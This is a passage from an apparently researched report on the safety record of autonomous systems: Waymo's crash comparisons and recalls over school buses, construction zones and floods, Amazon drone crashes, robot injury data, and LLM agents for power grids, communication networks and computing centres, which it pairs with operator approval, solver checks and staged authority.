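| Ten times higher | 5 | 88% |

The rule rarely causes a needless pause and usually catches a large change within a week, but would take about 12 weeks on average to catch a doubling in the rate of mistakes. A second rule that adds up mistakes over several months would catch smaller changes sooner. For a mistake that could easily kill someone, such as driving fast towards road workers, the threshold should be a single event.

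It is best to choose thresholds for pausing service in advance, because a pause costs money and there is always a case for waiting for more data. A narrow pause costs less. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons. Waymo declined and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

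### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Weekly thresholds can reveal a sudden change, but finding out whether a fleet is safer than the drivers it replaces takes far more driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

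The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
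| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate. Even the smallest reduction in each interval is large.

Waymo's researchers have published its method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper's main results were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer totals come from Waymo itself, but outsiders can check them because the company publishes the mileage and the list of crashes.

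People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the serious-injury benchmark, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

A more important objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, some of them in old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, involving Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, but if their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about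 64% lower than theirs.

The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%. Waymo had 88 with a reported injury, compared with 169 expected. These make up almost half of its injury crashes. Many could be the fault of the driver behind, but an unexpected stop by the Waymo could also contribute, and the totals don't separate the two.

Waymo acknowledges other limits. Its cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths alone, and its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. It also combines the results of all its software versions, so a good long-term average could hide a bad release. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results are limited evidence of how safely they would drive elsewhere.

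Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe even when its crash rate is falling. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

### The Santa Monica collision

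On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl, causing minor injuries, after she ran into the street from between two stopped vehicles near her school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times as much energy.

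Comparing the car with a modelled human driver makes it possible to assess a single crash without waiting for millions of miles of data. Assuming that the modelled driver is fully attentive also sets a higher standard than average human driving. But the result depends on when the model takes over. Waymo compares the two drivers in the "same situation", which presumably means both start at 17 mph.

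Waymo's figures imply that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, if both brake at 7 m/s². Even with that delay, a driver going 11 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The comparison therefore supports Waymo's claim that its car reacts faster than a person, but it doesn't show that the car drove as carefully as a good driver would have outside a school at drop-off time.

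NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) investigates whether the car drove with appropriate caution. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

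Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. It may have been, but a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could also reach 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently. The car's speed log should show which happened, but people have to decide how fast a careful driver would have gone, and they have to do so before they build the model.

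### School buses

To correct a fault, an operator first limits the danger, then reconstructs the incident, finds the cause, changes the system and tests the change. Developers should include a regression test, which they keep and rerun on every later version to catch the fault if it returns. For a bus violation, they could recreate the recorded scene in simulation and vary the traffic, the light and the position of the bus. After release, the operator still has to show that the fault has become rarer on real roads.

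Waymo went through most of these steps in autumn 2025. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced the problem to the August release, which had changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software wrongly determined that some cars that had stopped for a school bus were in its way, so they drove on to clear the way.

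On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to release a correction ahead of schedule. All affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known violation. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after every car had the correction. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* cites the Austin school district's report of one on 1 December. According to Blad, the district had counted 23 violations by late January, up from 19 when Waymo announced the recall. In the 12 January case, a remote assistant had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active, an error that correcting the software's priorities couldn't have prevented.

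Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The August release can't have caused any violations that happened before it. The recall may have removed one of several causes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

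Both statements can be true, because the November 2025 correction may have left many violations and later changes may have removed most of them. The recall filing lists 12 citations over about seven weeks. At that pace, there would have been about 34 in the 20 or so school weeks between March and the query. There were none, which is good evidence of improvement if police and school districts kept issuing citations in the same way.

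The citation record is weaker evidence that the cars have stopped breaking the rule, because a citation depends on someone recording the violation and acting on it. The first violation in Waymo's recall filing didn't lead to a citation. A better measure would be violations per 10,000 stopped buses, counted from the cars' recordings and checked against footage from the buses' cameras.

The same figure would help test the claim by Waymo's chief safety officer that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, but a fair comparison also requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met.

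### Construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

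Waymo paused freeway service and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possible cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the planner ranked a reasonable goal above a more important one. Developers who find such a fault should test other pairs of goals as well as the pair that caused the incident.

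The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and California's DMV restricted driverless freeway operation six days later. Waymo then suspended freeway service in all its markets. CBS News reports that the DMV will consider lifting the restriction only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to situations such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

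A summer without an incident could not have shown that the June remedy worked. The April and May incidents named in the recall filing fell on three dates in about 27 weeks of freeway service, or one every nine weeks. The Burlingame incident came 19 weeks after the restart. Even if the remedy had no effect, the chance of going 19 weeks without an incident would have been about one in eight. Showing an improvement with 95% confidence would have taken about 27 weeks without an incident, and longer if the cars were encountering fewer closures.

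This calculation counts dates because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones. When seven cars enter a construction zone on one day, that is closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

Waiting for incidents is also a poor way to test a remedy meant to protect road workers. Waymo could instead drive past several hundred different closures with safety drivers on board, and add simulated versions of the layouts its cars misread. The results would be more convincing if outsiders chose some of the layouts.

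Waymo has a strong commercial reason to resume freeway rides soon. Koopman notes in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that robotaxis need freeways to serve airports well. It is therefore useful that the DMV, and not only the company, will judge the evidence.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better sensing alone would not have been enough, because the car responded wrongly to a hazard it had already detected.

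Waymo restricted its service the same day, much faster than it corrected the school-bus fault. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Narrowing the ODD was the right first step because it took effect before engineers had a complete fix. NHTSA acknowledged the recall while Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and required an amended report describing that remedy.

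The restrictions depended on predicting where water would collect. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a storm. The company then suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

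Pausing service across the whole city protects people without requiring a car to judge the water's depth, but it also stops thousands of safe trips. To end the pauses, Waymo needs cars that stop before water they can't cross and recognise water they can. A car that stops for any water would avoid floods, but it would also refuse to drive through puddles and could block traffic after a shower.

### Why a good average can hide a recurring fault

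These incidents hardly affect Waymo's crash comparison. A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash, and the comparison excludes freeways.

Including entries into construction zones might barely change Waymo's average safety record. Suppose its cars entered these zones 20 times a year, with a 1% chance each time of seriously injuring a worker. That would add 0.2 serious injuries a year. Over all their miles, Waymo's cars have had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected from human drivers.

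But if freeway service grew tenfold and nobody fixed the fault, the cars would seriously injure two workers a year. A fault like this should be easier to remove than most human errors, because one correction can reach every car.

When a service has a low average but a recurring fault, there is good reason to keep it running and restrict the part where the fault occurs. California's restriction does this by keeping the cars off freeways but letting them continue on surface streets, where the evidence in their favour is strong.

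### Drones in the rain

In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported in 2025, using federal investigation records, that a software update had made the drones' lidar more likely to give wrong readings in rain. Each drone's software wrongly registered a landing and cut the motors about 200 feet above the ground.

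An earlier Amazon model had switches on its legs that closed when the drone touched the ground, but the MK30 didn't. Amazon disputed that removing them had caused the crashes. Still, a second kind of evidence that the drone had landed would have helped. Even without switches, software could reject a landing signal if the drone had been 60 metres up a tenth of a second earlier.

The test programme worked, because the faulty update brought down two drones at a test site rather than over a customer's garden. An update to the lidar software can change how a drone behaves in rain even if the engineers meant to improve something else, so regression tests for each update need to include new flights in rain, dust and fog.

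Amazon suspended customer deliveries by drone in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later, after changing how the drones measure altitude. It cited a risk that dust could distort the altitude readings, and said the crashes were not the main reason for the suspension.

Accident rates for drones are hard to calculate. In the United States, operators of most small drones must report accidents that cause a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property, but they don't have to report how many hours they fly. Without those hours, we can't tell whether ten accidents in a year is a low rate or a high one.

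### Robots and the missing hours

The best American data on robot injuries come from workplaces. Layne (2023) searched federal records of deaths at work and found 41 involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Most involved a stationary robot, and in most cases the robot struck the worker. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in reports of severe injuries between 2015 and 2022. Finger amputations and fractures were common.

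These numbers are probably too low. The severe-injury reports leave out many states that run their own safety programmes, and researchers can find an accident only if its description makes clear that a robot was involved. The descriptions also rarely show whether a learned model chose the movement. Most of the robots were conventional machines repeating programmed motions, so their record is a poor guide to the safety of a humanoid running a VLA.

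The larger gap is in data on exposure, meaning how long people spend near robots. Manufacturers know how many robots they sell, but few factories publish these hours. Suppose one factory has 100 robots behind fences, and technicians spend ten hours a year beside each, or 1,000 hours in total. Another has only ten robots, but each shares a workspace with people for 2,000 hours a year, which adds up to 20,000 hours.

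| | Fenced robots | Shared workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in a year | 1 | 2 |
| Injuries per 100 robots | 1 | 20 |
| Hours with a person nearby | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Injuries per 10,000 hours nearby | 10 | 1 |

The shared workspace has 20 times the injury rate per robot, but a tenth of the rate per hour that a robot spends beside a person. With only one or two injuries, chance could explain much of the difference, but the example shows that the number of robots is the wrong denominator for comparing their safety.

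Data on home robots is even scarcer. Hospital records sometimes include the name of the product that hurt someone, but not how many hours similar robots worked without hurting anyone. If a robot threw away someone's medication, the missed dose would probably not appear in any record of robot injuries.

Some of this would be easy to fix. A robot that slows down near people already measures how far away they are, so its software could, without storing any pictures, add up the hours it spends within a metre of someone. If manufacturers reported those hours by software version, along with injuries, protective stops and harmful plans that a checker rejected, a regulator could tell whether an update had made the robots more dangerous.

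## Applying the same methods to power grids, networks and computing centres

Researchers are also building agents to help run power grids, communication networks and computing centres, where a single wrong switching command can cut off a hospital. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that making these agents trustworthy is the same problem as making a driverless car trustworthy, but that each field describes it in different terms.

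### One problem in four fields

Al-Refai and colleagues start from the point at which a model's output becomes an action with consequences. In a car, this point is between the planner and the motors. In a power grid, it is between the calculation and the grid itself. In a communication network, it is between an operator's request and the routers' settings, and in a computing centre, between detecting a fault and recovering from it. Al-Refai and colleagues found that researchers in every field except communication networks add ways to recover from errors. They also found that researchers in all four fields put a conventional component at this point and limit what the model may do alone. They consider these limits their strongest evidence, because four engineering communities arrived at them independently.

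The communities may be less independent than that. Many of the agents run on the same few language models, and all four fields borrow from older work on control and fault tolerance. Checkpointing, one of the survey's main examples from computing, is decades older than language-model agents.

The survey rates 44 works as strong, partial or weak on safety, robustness, interpretability, auditability and security. Of the 14 on power grids, only one gets the top rating for safety. The ratings are the team's own, and they put agents on the same scale as standards, attacks and literature reviews. By contrast, when Mirto and colleagues classified their 262 papers on validating agentic systems, two people coded every paper independently, using fixed definitions. The survey is also a literature review, not a trial in which engineers move a method from one field to another and measure how well it works.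 Its comparison is most useful as a source of ideas to test, such as these four:

| Method | Power grid | Communication network | Computing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model proposes and a trusted component executes | The model suggests switch changes; a solver calculates their effect | The model turns a request into a formal policy; a compiler writes the settings | The model suggests where to restart a job; the scheduler enforces permissions |
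| Stated operating limits, like a car's ODD | Voltages, line loads, permitted switches | Permitted devices and types of traffic | Permitted jobs, memory and power use |
| Recovery after an error | Restore the earlier switch positions | Reload the last working settings | Restart from a saved copy |
| Authority granted in steps | Advise, then switch with approval, then switch alone in one district | Draft settings, then deploy them with approval, then manage low-priority traffic alone | Report faults, then restart jobs with approval, then restart small jobs alone |

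### Power grids

A power-flow solver calculates how electricity would flow through a given network. Engineers call each connection point a bus. At every bus *i*, the power that enters has to equal the power that the lines carry away:

*P*i = *V*i Σj *V*j [*G*ij cos(δi − δj) + *B*ij sin(δi − δj)].

Here *V* is voltage, δ is its phase angle, and *G* and *B* describe the electrical properties of the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. The solver finds voltages that satisfy all the equations at once, then calculates the load on each line.

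*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) lets engineers request power-grid calculations in ordinary language. A language model selects the calculation, a conventional solver runs it, and the system stores the results so people can trace the numbers in the answer. On a standard 118-bus network, all six language models tested succeeded at a task that involved finding the cheapest way to run the generators within the grid's limits.

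The models agreed less when asked which five lines would cause the most trouble if they failed. Five models chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini chose one different line and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, so either GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five missed the worst case. A correct solver can't prevent this kind of disagreement if the language model decides what to calculate or how to rank the results. A fixed program would be more dependable here. The network has only 186 lines and transformers, so the program can simulate the loss of each one and sort the results.

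Solver results need checking too. In one sample run, GridMind reported a solution as valid even though the generators produced 3,868 MW for a demand of 4,242 MW. The design calls for a recovery procedure when supply and demand don't balance, but the automatic check gave this solution 7.2 out of 10, and it was the language model's answer that pointed out the gap. The total probably left out one generator, because the run's log lists 53 and the paper lists 54 for this network.

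In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes changes to the grid. It can open or close switches, add batteries or cut demand, in that order of preference. Software tries the plan on a copy of the network and runs the solver again. If the plan doesn't improve matters, the software restores the copy and the model tries again. On test networks of up to 69 buses, four of six language models cleared every violation in every scenario. The other two, both smaller, succeeded 63% and 44% of the time. The fastest model took less than six seconds on average.

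A failed attempt on a copy harms nobody, but the paper's printed algorithm omits the restoring step and returns the altered network even if violations remain after the last attempt. Anyone who builds on it needs to add a final check before applying a plan to real switches. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as an exploration and have not yet compared it with conventional optimisation software or tested it on networks with thousands of buses.

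Checking and retrying are important because a language model's first repair is often incomplete. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a model that had only one attempt cleared all the violations in 0%, 23% and 0% of cases in three sets of tests.

### Communication networks

In a communication network, working out what the operator wants is often the difficult step. *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2021) describes LUMI, a system built for university networks. If an operator types "Inspect traffic for the dorm", a learned model identifies the action and the place. LUMI then writes a short policy in a formal language called Nile, which amounts to "add packet inspection for the dorm", and asks the operator to confirm it. A compiler turns the confirmed policy into settings, so the learned model never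 writes them directly.

"Block traffic from YouTube" and "Block traffic from the dorms" are similar requests, but they need different settings because the first refers to a service and the second to a place. LUMI extracted such details with high precision from requests based on the published policies of 50 American universities, and it compiled and deployed policies in less than a second. In a study of 26 people, 88.5% said they would rather use LUMI, alone or alongside ordinary commands, but this preference doesn't show that they would notice a wrong translation.

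Confirming the policy also doesn't show the operator how it will affect the rest of the network. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) notes that LUMI's translation doesn't account for the network's current state. For example, a new rule that blocks video in the dorm could contradict an older one that reserves capacity for online lectures. Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking*, added a module that looks for ambiguities between a new request and settings already in use. They also warn that most of the language-model systems they reviewed focus more on correct syntax than on whether the settings do what the operator meant.

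### Computing centres

A large computation can run for weeks on thousands of computers. If each of 10,000 computers fails once in five years on average, one of them will fail about every 4.4 hours. Checkpointing saves the state of the computation at intervals, so that after a failure it can restart from the latest copy. If saving takes *C* minutes, the copies are *T* minutes apart and failures are *M* minutes apart on average, the share of time lost is roughly

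*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work repeated after failures, which averages half an interval per failure. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). With *C* = 5 and *M* = 263, the best interval is about 51 minutes, and the computation loses about 20% of its time. Without checkpoints, a two-week computation would almost never finish.

Al-Refai and colleagues point out that checkpointing can't detect corrupted data, so it may save the corruption too. Another method builds checksums into the calculation, so software can detect many wrong results when the sums don't match. The survey also describes rollback systems for agents, which log each action with the action that reverses it. An agent that has moved a job to another computer can move it back, but it can restore a deleted file only if a copy exists.

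### An agent that proposes grid switching

Suppose feeder A, a line that supplies part of a town, is rated for 300 amperes but is carrying 330. Feeder B next to it has the same rating and is carrying 200. An agent can propose switching some streets from A to B.

The utility first sets limits. Every voltage must stay within 5% of its normal value, and no line may exceed its rating even if demand rises by 10%. No street may lose power during the change. The agent may use only six remote-controlled switches, and none that a repair crew has locked. The rule about locked switches is essential because the solver has no information about people, and without it the solver would approve a plan that sent power into a line someone was repairing.

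Before the agent proposes anything, software compares the currents the solver calculates for the present network with the measured ones. If they differ by more than 5%, a switch may not be in its recorded position, and the agent has to leave the problem to the operator. Otherwise, the solver checks each proposal.

| Proposal | Feeder A now | Feeder B now | A and B if demand rises 10% | Decision |
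|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 330 A | 200 A | 363 A and 220 A | A is overloaded |
| Move 90 A | 240 A | 290 A | 264 A and 319 A | Rejected: B could overload |
| Move 70 A | 260 A | 270 A | 286 A and 297 A | Sent to the operator |

The order of switching matters too. If the agent disconnects the streets from A first, the streets lose power until it connects them to B. If it connects them to B first, the two feeders briefly form a loop, so the solver must also check the currents in that loop.

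The operator receives these figures and the switching order, then approves or rejects the plan. Approval lapses after two minutes because demand keeps changing. If the agent has no acceptable plan within five minutes, the operator follows a written procedure, such as cutting some demand on A. Protective relays can still disconnect an overloaded line, and the agent has no access to their settings.

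Reversing the switches is a poor fallback here because it would overload A again. The plan needs another safe state, such as one the operator can reach by asking factories on both feeders to use less power.

The record should include the measurements, switch positions, software versions, rejected proposals and operator's decision. It should also include the currents measured afterwards, which show whether the solver's prediction was right.

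To test the agent, engineers could replay 1,000 past overloads, then repeat them with planted errors such as a missing sensor or a wrongly recorded switch. A second solver from another supplier could check the results. The agent could then make proposals during real overloads, but operators would see them only after making their own decisions. If 300 independent proposals passed the solver and none turned out to be unsafe, engineers could be 95% confident that at most 1% of proposals that pass the solver are unsafe. At 20 overloads a month, collecting 300 proposals would take 15 months.

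The utility could then send the agent's plans to the switches once an operator approves them, and later let the agent act alone on these two feeders. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest that an agent's authority could grow as it receives positive feedback. A count of checked proposals is a better basis for this than a few quiet months, in which the agent may have faced nothing difficult. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project from GridMind, adds that a utility must keep sensitive grid data inside its own systems, connect the agent to existing control software, and get regulators to accept decisions made with AI.

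### Conditions for transfer

This design relies on calculating what a switching plan will do before anyone carries it out. A car cannot calculate whether a child behind a parked van is about to run into the road. Even for a grid, a basic power-flow calculation describes only the state after the grid settles, so engineers need another simulation to check the first few seconds after switching. In a communication network, software can work out which traffic new settings will block, but not whether the operator wanted to block it.

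The design also needs a safe state to return to. Computing centres often have one, because a computation can resume from a saved point. A router can reload its old settings, but that doesn't help someone whose emergency call failed in the meantime, just as a car can't undo hitting someone. Bad router settings can also cut off the connection that the operator needs to correct them, so some routers restore the old settings automatically unless the operator confirms the new ones within a few minutes.

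The check has to cover everything the action could affect. Suppose a second agent wants to move 50 amperes from feeder C to feeder B while the first is moving 70 there from feeder A. Each plan is safe alone, but together they put 320 amperes on B, so the utility has to check such plans together or in sequence. Overloads can also spread. If three lines share a load equally at 70% of their ratings and one fails, the other two each carry 105%. If protection then disconnects one of those, the last line carries 210%. Most car crashes stay local, although the San Francisco power failure showed that robotaxis in a fleet can also have problems at the same time.

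Finally, developers need a baseline for judging the agent. Waymo can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but there is no equivalent rate for grid operators. Utilities record power cuts, but storms and ageing equipment cause many of them, and large blackouts are too rare and too varied to give a useful average. A utility could instead compare the agent's plans with what its operators did in the same situations, and with the plans of conventional optimisation software.

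### What vehicle and robot developers could borrow

Repeating a request back to the user, as LUMI does, would suit ambiguous instructions that are not urgent. If a passenger says "drop me by the blue car", a robotaxi could show the exact spot on a screen and wait for a yes. It should not ask for confirmation when someone shouts "stop".

Applying rollback to household robots would mean making their tasks reversible. A robot clearing a table could put anything it doesn't recognise in a tray for a day instead of in the bin. If it mistook someone's tablets for packaging, they would still be there when the next dose was due. The robot wouldn't need to understand medicine, but it would need to recognise when it was unsure, or else put everything except plates and cups in the tray.

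Robotaxi companies could also adopt a planning rule from grid operators, who generally run the network so that it stays within its limits after losing any one line or generator. A robotaxi company could plan in the same way for the loss of any one substation, mobile network or remote-assistance centre. In the earlier example of a power failure, the 52 available agents could support only about 260 cars that asked for help at every dark junction. Under this rule, the company would keep no more than 260 such cars in any area that depends on one substation, or show that its cars could cross dark junctions safely without asking for help.
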